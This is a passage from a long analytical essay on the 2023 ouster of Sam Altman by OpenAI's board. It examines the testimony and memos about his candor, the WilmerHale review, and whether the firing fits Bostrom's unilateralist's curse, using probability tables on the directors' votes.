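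- Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and another Anthropic co-founder.
- Altman retaliated in subtle ways after Murati gave him critical feedback.
- Altman lied to Murati about what OpenAI's top lawyer thought of sending a new model to the company's safety reviewers.

Only the last of these concerns safety, and none is about lying to the board. They describe a chief executive whom his own executives could not trust. That makes the separate complaint about his candor with directors more plausible, since someone who misleads his deputies may well mislead his board.

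Much of this story could also have happened without any lies. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* mentions that Sutskever and Murati both complained of a management style that avoided conflict. A manager who dislikes conflict may tell two people what each wants to hear and hope they never compare what they were told. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he saw the episode with Pachocki as lying, but his own lawyer objected and the questioning moved on before he answered.

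Murati's testimony is close to the memo, as one would expect, since the memo's screenshots came from her. She was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always", and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, whereas Sutskever, who had much of the same evidence, thought he should go.

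Some support comes from outside this small group. Geoffrey Irving, who worked under Altman at OpenAI for two years, has said publicly that Altman was always nice to him but lied to him on various occasions and treated some of Irving's friends worse.

One of the memo's supporting stories looks weak. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman ran before he worked full time at OpenAI, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this at third hand, from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Toner later went further and said that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, denies this and says the firm told Altman to choose between the two jobs and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham has long admired Altman, and three anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the firm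 had asked Altman to leave, but Graham, unlike Sutskever, was there at the time.

Sutskever's memo is 52 pages long according to his deposition, but about 70 according to an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. The investigation was based partly on documents that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes its description of these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

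The 52-page and 70-page figures probably don't conflict. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a newsletter article about the investigation, describes the 70 pages as a dossier on both Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever testified that he had also written a memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. If the 70 pages combine the two memos, the one on Brockman would be about 18 pages long, but nobody has confirmed this and that memo is not public. The document on Altman was 52 pages long according to sworn testimony, and the larger figure is no reason to think the case against him was longer.

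### The safety review and the test in India

OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared one model to skip this review. The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

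She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she then made sure the model went through the review anyway. If so, the safeguard worked because she did not take Altman's word for it.

Murati is a strong witness because she heard both Altman and Kwon herself. But she did not know firsthand what Kwon had told Altman, who might have misunderstood legal advice or heard what he wanted to hear. Her testimony and the passage in Sutskever's memo count as one piece of evidence, because Sutskever got the story from her and never asked Kwon about it. He said at his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or even whether Altman had been for or against the review.

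In the other safety episode, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, and Altman did not tell the board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the release in India as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. The directors faulted Altman for not telling them about Microsoft's breach, but his silence counts against him only if he knew about the test when he should have been reporting it.

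Neither account includes harm to users. In his reply in court, Altman addressed safety only in broad terms, saying he had certainly not been trying to do anything "other than make safe AI and distribute it to humanity".

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, members of the new board, formed a special committee to oversee the investigation that Altman had accepted as a condition of his return. They interviewed several law firms, according to OpenAI (2023), and hired WilmerHale on 8 December.

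OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024, when it announced that Altman was rejoining the board. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. It examined the management and governance problems raised with the old board, and others it found itself.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to his dismissal. It also found that the directors' public statement, which accused him of a lack of candor, accurately described their reasons. This is useful evidence against the theory that the accusation was a cover story. It does not establish whether the accusation was true, and OpenAI's summary includes no finding on whether Altman lied.

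According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

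WilmerHale's best-known finding is that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On these findings, the directors were free either to fire Altman or to keep him. The second half is much weaker than the acquittal people sometimes take it for, because very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to dismiss him.

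OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that the company had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had kept the full report from employees, the press and the public. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* replies that companies rarely publish internal investigations, and that the complaint is ironic coming from directors who had explained so little themselves. Both points are fair, but the summary is still hard to check.

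OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop reported that the lawyers had submitted one, and Toner and McCauley wrote as if there were one. The statement mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times, and it attributes the summary to the committee. So the public has the client's account of what its lawyers found.

How far to trust the review depends partly on the new directors who commissioned it. The old directors had asked Taylor and Summers to join the board, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argues that the new directors would have fired Altman again if the review had uncovered something egregious. That argument has some force, but less than four months earlier they had watched nearly the whole staff threaten to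 leave over his dismissal, so the evidence would have had to be very bad for them to fire him again.

### How far "fired over safety" is accurate

The phrase is wrong if it means that the directors thought a product was dangerous. During the crisis some people speculated that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, but Toner rejected that explanation in the podcast interview, as Fortune (2024) reports. WilmerHale's finding also contradicts it. Taylor cited the finding against Toner when the podcast came out, and said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. However, he and Toner do not really disagree about whether fear of a product led to the firing.

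The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI 12 Battle of the Board Redux*, calling the safety explanation a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who worries that AI might get out of control. He thinks Hagey's reporting confirms this, and it does support his main point, since the quarrels it describes are mostly about honesty and power.

Still, safety had something to do with the firing. Two of Hagey's examples, the GPT-4 enhancements and the test in India, are about safety procedures. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the safe creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all subjects, among those goals. McCauley worried that the board was losing control of the company just when "the stakes" were going to get much higher.

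David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury the clearest argument for connecting the two. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer answered that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. The assumption was probably wrong, if Murati did get the model reviewed. But his reasoning also applies to an attempt to skip the review, provided Altman knew his claim was false.

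Directors who believed that a committee had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements would not ask about the two it had not approved. Those two may have been harmless, but the directors had no reason to check after the false report. They could not test the models themselves, and most of what they knew about OpenAI's safety work came from Altman, whose work they were supposed to judge. If they could not rely on him about a minor feature in 2022, they had no grounds for relying on him later about a system that might do serious damage, when a mistake could be much harder to undo. A director could therefore vote to remove Altman for safety reasons while believing that everything OpenAI had released was safe.

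## Did a board majority act unilaterally?

People who call the firing unilateral may mean that the directors acted alone, without authority, in secret, or in haste. The unilateralist's curse is only about acting alone.

The complaint about the board's authority appeared within a day. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Brockman as "shocked and saddened", which is much milder than the headline. The bylaws plainly gave the directors the power they used.

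The board majority certainly acted in secret. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, according to Field and Lopatto's summary in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

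The complaint about haste is also fair. Sutskever himself called the process rushed, and Nadella described the firing in court as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Secrecy and haste can both make a decision worse, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the unilateralist's curse. One person who decides openly after months of thought can still be subject to it.

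Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November, the day before the announcement, all four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive. All four had to agree, whether or not they had already removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for calling the firing an instance of the curse needs something like the following:

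1. Several people could each bring about Altman's removal, whatever the others thought.
2. Each of them judged separately whether it was a good idea, and their errors were at least partly independent.
3. All of them wanted the common good.
4. The removal was worth the same whoever carried it out.
5. The removal was a mistake, and it happened because the person with the most favorable estimate could go ahead.

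Even if all of this were true, one bad result would be weak evidence of the curse. The curse is a claim about how often groups take bad steps, and even careful groups sometimes take them. But the premises about power, motives and value can each be checked against what the directors did, and the premise about power fits their actions least well.

### Four signatures

In the strict form of the curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe, each agent can act alone, but no OpenAI director could remove Altman alone. The table shows how much this difference matters if, as they assume, errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. V* is the true value of the removal.

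| Who has to favor the removal | A bad removal (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good removal (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of six directors | 64.5% | over 99.9% |
| Any two of six | 24.4% | 99.9% |
| At least four of six | 0.7% | 94.5% |
| All four directors other than Altman and Brockman | 0.06% | 50.1% |

When V* is −1, each director wrongly favors the removal with probability 0.159. All four do so with probability 0.159 to the fourth power, or about 0.0006. The figure for at least four of six adds up the chances of exactly four, five and six directors being wrong:

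15 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841² + 6 × 0.159⁵ × 0.841 + 0.159⁶ ≈ 0.007

The bottom row is the most realistic, because Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to consider their own removal with an open mind. If they were certain to vote no, the other four had to be unanimous. That requirement makes a bad removal about a thousand times less likely than if any one of the six could act alone.

Requiring all four to agree also makes a good removal hard to achieve. Any of them could stop it by refusing to sign or by telling Altman about the plan, so among themselves they were in a spoiler case. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples of spoiling is a committee that cannot hold a valid meeting unless every member attends. The removal goes ahead only 23 percent of the time with V* = +0.5, half the time with V* = +1, and 91 percent of the time with V* = +2. On these assumptions, a board like OpenAI's would be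 much more likely to keep a bad chief executive than to dismiss a good one.

Haste weakens the protection without removing it. If rushing had doubled the directors' typical error, the chance of all four wrongly favoring a removal with V* = −1 would rise from 0.06 to 0.9 percent. That is still far below the 15.9 percent chance that one director, judging alone with ordinary care, would make the same mistake.

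The directors' procedure comes close to two of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues recommend: deferring to an existing institution and holding a majority vote. The directors did not put the question to all six board members, but a four-to-two vote would have been a majority anyway. However, because they left out Altman and Brockman, the full board never discussed the decision. Bostrom and colleagues treat discussion as the first defense, ahead of voting.

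The paper offers one argument for leaving someone out. It describes five hypothetical nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The four might reasonably exclude the fifth, because it would influence their choices without giving up any of its own freedom. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" is roughly this kind of complaint. But it was a prediction about Altman, who had not said that he would defy a vote, and it applies less well to Brockman.

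Taken at face value, the model's result is even more favorable to the directors than this. Suppose the removal was equally likely, before anyone voted, to be worth +1 or −1. Four independent votes in favor would then make the odds about 790 to 1 that it was a good idea, which is more confidence than anyone should have in a personnel decision. If the four were really sharing one judgment, their agreement would support odds of only about 5 to 1. Nearly all the reassurance in the bottom row of the table therefore depends on their errors being independent.

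### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever waited at least a year for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" to Altman. This looks like a way around the safeguard of a vote, since requiring a majority does little to restrain someone who can choose when to hold the vote.

Suppose that Altman and Brockman would always have voted against removing Altman, and that the other directors would have judged the matter on its merits. On the nine-member board of early 2023, where a removal took five votes, a bad removal would have passed 0.16 percent of the time and a good one 91.5 percent. By November, those chances had fallen to 0.06 and 50.1 percent. On these assumptions, the departures made Altman harder to remove, because the board had lost three possible votes against him while the number needed had fallen only from five to four.

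Sutskever evidently assumed that some of the three directors who left would have backed Altman. If all three had, the four who later fired him could not have reached the five votes needed on a board of nine. Once any two of the three had gone, those four were a majority of seven. Waiting therefore reduced the number of possible opponents, though Sutskever still needed at least four votes.

That matters if those opponents would have had honest reasons. Among the seven directors apart from Altman and Brockman, a split of four to three would be much weaker evidence for the removal than four to none. In the model, it would lower the odds from 790 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Nobody knows how Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have voted. Zilis had her own complaint about the release of ChatGPT, so she was not a certain vote for Altman. Sutskever did not describe arranging any of the departures.

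The year of waiting raises a separate worry about repeated chances to act. Directors can reconsider a decision to keep a chief executive the next month, while a dismissal is supposed to be final. One person with many chances to act is therefore a little like many people with one chance each. If a single director with full power reassessed a bad removal (V* = −1) every month for a year, making a new independent error each time, the director would have an 87.4 percent chance of acting at least once.

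Requiring all four directors to favor the removal in the same month cuts this to 0.8 percent. But people who have lost faith in a colleague tend not to regain it. If each director stayed convinced once convinced, the chance that all four would favor removal by the end of the year would be 58 percent. That figure is extreme because it assumes each director forms twelve independent opinions of the same colleague in a year, which nobody does. With three independent judgments, the chance falls to 2.7 percent.

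Waiting also gives directors time to gather more evidence. If a director averaged four equally good and independent impressions, the typical error would halve, and the chance of wrongly favoring the removal would fall from 15.9 to 2.3 percent. But waiting can make a mistake more likely if people just add to a case they already believe instead of weighing everything they learn. Sutskever's own account sounds more like adding to a case, since he had already told the independent directors his view when one or more of them asked him for "supporting screenshots".

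The directors also had reason to think they could not wait much longer. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that Altman had tried to remove Toner and that success would have given him a temporary majority. He could then have made it permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern thought everyone on the board understood this, which would explain why they had been unable to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

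This argument works only if Sutskever would have sided with Altman. Without Toner, the board would have had five members, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman. But Altman may well have been counting on Sutskever, and the independent directors could not be sure of Sutskever's vote. He did change sides three days after the firing. If they believed that Altman had to go, it was reasonable to act while they had Sutskever's vote, though that would not excuse skipping an inquiry that took only a few days.

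### The directors' motives

A removal for private advantage would fall outside the model. Critics have suggested such motives for three of the four directors.

D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that gives people access to chatbots from several companies. In early November 2023 OpenAI announced a store for customized versions of ChatGPT, which looked like a competitor to Poe. This gave D'Angelo a real conflict of interest, and Sutskever thought he was most likely the director who had asked for the memo. But the case that he fired Altman to protect Poe rests almost entirely on the timing. Poe also offered OpenAI's models, so a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt Poe. And Altman agreed to return to a board that included D'Angelo, which would be surprising if he thought D'Angelo had fired him for that reason.

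Sutskever allegedly resented losing influence at OpenAI. His memo gives this some support, because in it he complains that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him. However, he had a great deal to lose. According to Reuters, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. It was presumably worth much less in 2023, and he did not expect the staff to revolt, so he may not have felt he was risking it. Even so, he had no obvious financial reason to destabilize the company.

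Toner had the most immediate personal reason to remove Altman, since he was trying to get her off the board. Her defenders see the quarrel as part of the case against him. Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, concludes that Altman tried to force out someone he disliked by lying to directors about what their colleagues had said. If so, Toner could have wanted to keep her seat and also had good reason to think Altman should be removed. Outsiders cannot separate the two motives, and perhaps she couldn't either.

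Another suspicion is that the directors acted for a faction. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. That movement uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has long funded work on AI risk. The law firm Foley & Lardner saw no apparent conflict of interest in the firing, unless the directors' main purpose was to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer linked Toner through Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with the funder, and through him to his wife, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

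The brief talks about merging with Anthropic are poor evidence for this theory, because they took place after the firing, when the company was already in trouble. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most supportive of the merger, and according to Field and Lopatto, she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever, without whom there was no majority, was also an unlikely member of a faction with Toner and McCauley. He was very unhappy about the proposed merger, disapproved of Toner's article praising Anthropic, and did not often talk to either of them in 2023.

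There is also some direct evidence that the directors were concerned for the common good, though much of it comes from them. McCauley testified that people at OpenAI had started to copy Altman's lying, which is a concern about the company rather than her own position. A text message that Murati sent to Altman during the crisis is better evidence, because she was trying to bring him back and had no reason to flatter the board. In Field's account, she told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". If they had been acting for their own advantage, they would presumably have cared whether the company survived.

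The directors' motives were probably mixed, but a single selfish director would not have changed the calculation much. If one of the four would have signed whatever the merits, the other three would still all have had to be wrong, which happens 0.4 percent of the time when V* is −1. With two such directors, the figure is 2.5 percent. Selfishness makes a bad decision more likely, but it is a different problem from the curse, and requiring four votes protects against both.

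### What the removal was worth

The assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it fits the release of rabbits in Australia, because the rabbits breed just as fast whoever releases them. It fits the dismissal of a chief executive less well, because a dismissal achieves little unless the company's employees accept it.

DailyAI quotes Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, as saying that the board had the power on paper, but that much of the real power seemed to lie with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. The four directors could remove Altman as chief executive but could not make anyone work for his replacement.

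Suppose the removal was worth +1 if the staff accepted it and −2 if they refused. Its expected value would be positive only if the chance of acceptance was above two thirds. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, so acceptance must have seemed close to certain to him. He could have been right about Altman and still badly wrong about the removal. The directors were judging both Altman and how the staff would react, and their long discussions of his honesty could not improve the second judgment.

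The chance of acceptance also depended on who supported the decision. Murati supplied most of the evidence in the memo and was well known to the staff. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought this was backwards because Murati could have legitimized it herself. In her view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". The dismissal might have had a quite different value if Murati had openly supported it, but she says she had wanted Altman to stay, so her support may never have been available.

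By Monday 20 November, Sutskever had changed his mind about the value of removing Altman. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he signed the employee letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both had an interest in describing their change of position as a rescue. But more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and OpenAI would probably not have survived if they had.

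Toner apparently judged even that outcome differently. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. The disagreement was about what counts as good, as well as about what would happen. The model covers people who misjudge one true value, but not people who agree on the facts and rank the outcomes differently.

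Toner's answer makes some sense if the mission is to benefit humanity and not to keep a particular company alive, but it fits the situation less well because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and the staff. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". If OpenAI had shut down, the same people would probably have built the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

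### Which group to count

The result also depends on who counts as a member of the group. The curse, strictly defined, did not apply among the directors, because none of them could act alone. If anything, removal was too difficult because all four had to agree.

Others count everyone with a stake in OpenAI as part of the group, including its employees, investors and customers. On this view, four people imposed a decision on thousands who had no say. Most of OpenAI's staff would presumably have voted against the directors if polled, at least once the firing was public.

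But this is a complaint about legitimacy. In the model, the risk rises with the number of people who can take an action, not the number it affects. OpenAI's employees and investors had no power to dismiss Altman, so including them in the group does not change the chance of a mistaken dismissal. It is also not obvious that they were the right people to ask. The directors' duty was to the mission, which was meant to benefit humanity. Nobody could poll humanity, and a director who deferred to a poll of shareholders and staff would have been abandoning that duty.

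The curse applies again if the group is everyone worried about AI safety who can take drastic steps that could harm the others. Its members might include directors of AI companies, researchers who could leak documents, and activists who could blockade an office. None of them needs the others' permission, and when one fails badly, the rest may lose credibility too. The OpenAI board is a single agent in this group, and it could fire Altman whatever the other members thought.

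Only OpenAI's board could fire Altman, so this version requires changing the model's initiative to any drastic step whose consequences the whole group bears. If twenty such agents each consider a step with V* = −1, and each judges as well as one person, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 96.8 percent, and on average about three would. The damage can also add up, because a leak, a blockade and a failed dismissal each do separate harm. With Australia's rabbits, by contrast, one person's release was enough, and a second would have changed little.

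These figures treat each of the twenty agents as a single person. If each were a board on which four people had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty would take a bad step would be only about 1.3 percent. The curse applies to the wider group only to the extent that boards like OpenAI's judge no better than a single person would, as they might if all their members relied on the same few sources.

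## Whom the directors consulted, and how independent their judgments were

The four directors who agreed that Altman should go may not have reached that view independently. Much of what they knew about his conduct inside OpenAI came from two executives, Murati and Sutskever, and Sutskever was also one of the four.

### The weeks before the vote

Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reports. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, Murati wrote that constant panic over projects and people was causing chaos. According to Field, she also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so she didn't hear about them from others.

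The board heard much harsher complaints a year later. Toner gives her fullest account in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). In a series of conversations, mostly in October 2023, two executives told the directors things they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said they couldn't trust Altman, didn't think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI, and didn't think he would change. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and documents to support their claims.

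Toner did not name the two, but several press reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever. Her trial testimony fits this, since she said those two had materially advanced the board's own concerns. By Toner's account, the directors had already been trying for some time to fix their problems with Altman by setting up better structures and processes.

Sutskever wrote his memo in response to the directors' request for screenshots during these conversations. Toner says that the directors talked everything over "very intensively" for several weeks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she also denied the widely repeated story that a letter from employees about a research breakthrough prompted the decision, calling it "totally false".

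The directors told almost nobody what they were planning. Toner mentions one exception, "our legal team", but does not say what the lawyers advised. Murati reportedly learned of the decision on the evening of 16 November, when the directors needed her to take over as interim chief executive. Altman, Brockman, the other executives, the staff and Microsoft found out the next day.

Murati's part is still disputed. Through her lawyer, she denied in 2024 that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and said she had given the directors only feedback he already knew. The 2022 document partly supports her account, although the passages Field quotes are about management and include no accusation that Altman lied. Toner said the two executives had since tried to minimize what they told the board, and that "these were not casual conversations".

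Both women could be largely right. Murati may have told the directors that Altman was the wrong leader, and even discussed his removal with Sutskever, without wanting them to dismiss him that month. But the directors needed to know whether she would defend a dismissal to the staff. Toner does not describe anyone asking Murati that in October, when the answer could still have changed the plan.

### What Sutskever checked

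At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo section by section and asked him whom he had spoken to. He had spoken to Murati, whose screenshots included one of text messages between Altman and Brockman, but he had not checked her stories with Kwon or Lightcap.

In the memo, Sutskever also named colleagues who might have confirmed or contradicted parts of it. Diane Yoon had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever had not spoken to her about them. He listed Peter Welinder as a witness, but as far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder. He suggested that the memo's readers talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and he had never discussed it with the other directors.

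When the lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had also thought he knew Altman's position on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and realized only later that his knowledge was secondhand. He said he learned from the experience "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not call his reliance on Murati a mistake. He said secondhand knowledge can be very useful, but it is "an invitation for further investigation".

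This account reflects badly on how Sutskever prepared the memo, but it weakens some parts of the memo more than others. Screenshots of Altman's messages are evidence of what he wrote, even though Murati could choose which ones to send and leave out their context. The Y Combinator story had much less evidence behind it, as did a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer. Sutskever took both from Murati without checking.

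Sutskever also had some evidence of his own, as one of the two people to whom Altman had allegedly given conflicting accounts of how OpenAI would be run. He said he had been "pretty careful" and had included the screenshots to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. That is a reasonable way to show a pattern of behavior, but fifty small pieces are less convincing than they look if the same person chose nearly all of them.

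An account can also become harsher as people pass it on. In his memo's heading for the safety-review episode, Sutskever accused Altman of "lying to Mira". Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth, but she also called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between him and Kwon, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. A director who knew of the episode only from the memo would not have known about this milder description.

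Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing within days, but *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he stood by it by the time of the trial. He does criticize the process as rushed.

### What the other directors knew for themselves

Toner's and McCauley's accounts suggest that the board depended less on Murati. Several of their main complaints, such as those about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, concerned what Altman had or had not told the board, which the directors could remember without a memo. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reports that McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior. She added that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

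The directors also made at least one proper check. Altman had allegedly misreported McCauley as wanting Toner gone, so they asked McCauley whether she did. Sutskever failed to check with Kwon in the same way.

Toner and McCauley had much less direct knowledge of life inside the company. McCauley testified that the board "was hearing about" a toxic culture. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that board members are generally not the best people to describe a company's culture, because they don't spend their days among its employees. Sutskever remembered both women coming to the office about as often as the board met, though not for every meeting. They seemed to him somewhat familiar with OpenAI's operations, but he found this hard to assess.

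The new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which OpenAI announced in March 2024. A hotline might have given the old directors evidence from more than a couple of executives.

It is unclear whether either woman followed up on the memo. Neither Toner's interviews nor the reports of McCauley's testimony describe conversations with the people Sutskever named. That is only weak evidence that none took place, because Toner says she still has confidentiality obligations as a former director and has to be careful about statements that lawyers could compare. She also says she is not hiding a shocking secret and that the details she leaves out are mostly boring. Sutskever is a poor witness on this because he rarely talked to either of them.

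WilmerHale is a better source here because its lawyers interviewed the former directors. It found that the board made no full inquiry, which is consistent with a few phone calls but not with any systematic attempt to test the memo.

The four directors therefore seem to have had roughly two bodies of evidence: the board's own experience of Altman, and what Murati and Sutskever reported from inside the company.

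### How much shared evidence matters

The 0.06 percent chance that all four directors wrongly favor a removal with V* = −1 assumes that their errors are independent. If they all rely on one estimate, they share its error, and the chance rises to 15.9 percent, the same as for one director deciding alone.

The directors' errors were probably somewhere between unrelated and identical. Correlation measures how closely errors move together, and here it runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The table assumes the same correlation between every pair of directors. Its last column gives the odds that a unanimous vote is right if the removal was equally likely beforehand to be worth +1 or −1.

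| Correlation of the four directors' errors | A bad removal (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good removal (V* = +1) goes ahead | Odds that a unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.06% | 50.1% | 790 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 62.7% | 29 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.1% | 71.6% | 12 to 1 |
| 1 (one shared estimate) | 15.9% | 84.1% | 5 to 1 |

If the directors had two separate bodies of evidence, each with a 15.9 percent chance of misleading them, a wrong removal required both to be misleading. The chance of that is 0.159 squared, or 2.5 percent, close to the figure for a correlation of 0.5. This estimate may be too low, because the two bodies of evidence were not fully separate. Sutskever contributed to both, and directors who had already stopped believing Altman would probably have read Murati's screenshots in the way least favorable to him.

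Shared evidence also has an advantage that critics of the board's reliance on Murati tend to overlook. If all four directors must agree to a removal, they block half of good removals (V* = +1) when their estimates are independent, but only 15.9 percent when they share one estimate. If good and bad removals are equally common, directors with independent estimates reach the right result 75 percent of the time, and directors who share one reach it 84 percent of the time.

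Relying on the same evidence made the board's unanimity less informative, though it did not necessarily make the board a worse judge overall. Each director could take reassurance from the other three's agreement, even though some of it came from having read the same screenshots.

If the four had formed independent estimates and then acted on the average, they would have been right 97.7 percent of the time. Their weeks of discussion brought them closer to doing this, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend discussion for this reason. But discussion helps most when people bring different evidence, and everyone in these discussions had come to distrust Altman. Altman and Brockman, the two directors most likely to have evidence in his favor, did not know about the discussions.

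### The error about the staff

The directors also judged how the staff would react, and their errors on this question were probably much more alike. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. This is consistent with Sutskever's expectation that the staff would be indifferent.

Time magazine reported in December 2023 that the directors had been ready for pressure from investors and the press but misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI, partly because senior leaders had complained to them about Altman. If so, the executives who shaped the board's view of his conduct also gave it a false impression of how the staff felt. They could have done this without exaggerating, because people who are content with their chief executive rarely ask to see the board. Directors who listen only to people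 who come to them will therefore overestimate how many want a change.

Toner thinks fear also played a part. She says employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were very scared of opposing him. If she is right, Altman had more critics than was apparent, and the directors had some excuse for not taking the lack of open complaint as support. But people too frightened to criticize their chief executive are also unlikely to defend the directors who fire him, at least while he might come back.

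More evidence about Altman could not have corrected this error. Suppose the dismissal would succeed only if the directors were right about both Altman and the staff. If they had an 80 percent chance of being right about Altman and, independently, a 50 percent chance of being right about the staff, the dismissal would have a 40 percent chance of success. Even if they were sure to be right about Altman, that chance would rise only to 50 percent. Requiring four votes did not help much either, since all four directors apparently made the same error.

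### The case for secrecy

Toner said it was "very clear to all of us" that Altman would fight if he had any inkling of the plan, and she expected him to do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever shared that fear, but he gave a less specific reason for using disappearing email. He worried the memos would leak, and when the lawyer asked what he thought would happen then, he called it "a generalized concern".

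The directors had good reason for this fear. Altman was already trying to remove one of them. They needed all four votes, so he could have stopped them by winning over just one person, and Sutskever did later change sides. A leak could also have exposed the executives who had confided in the board.

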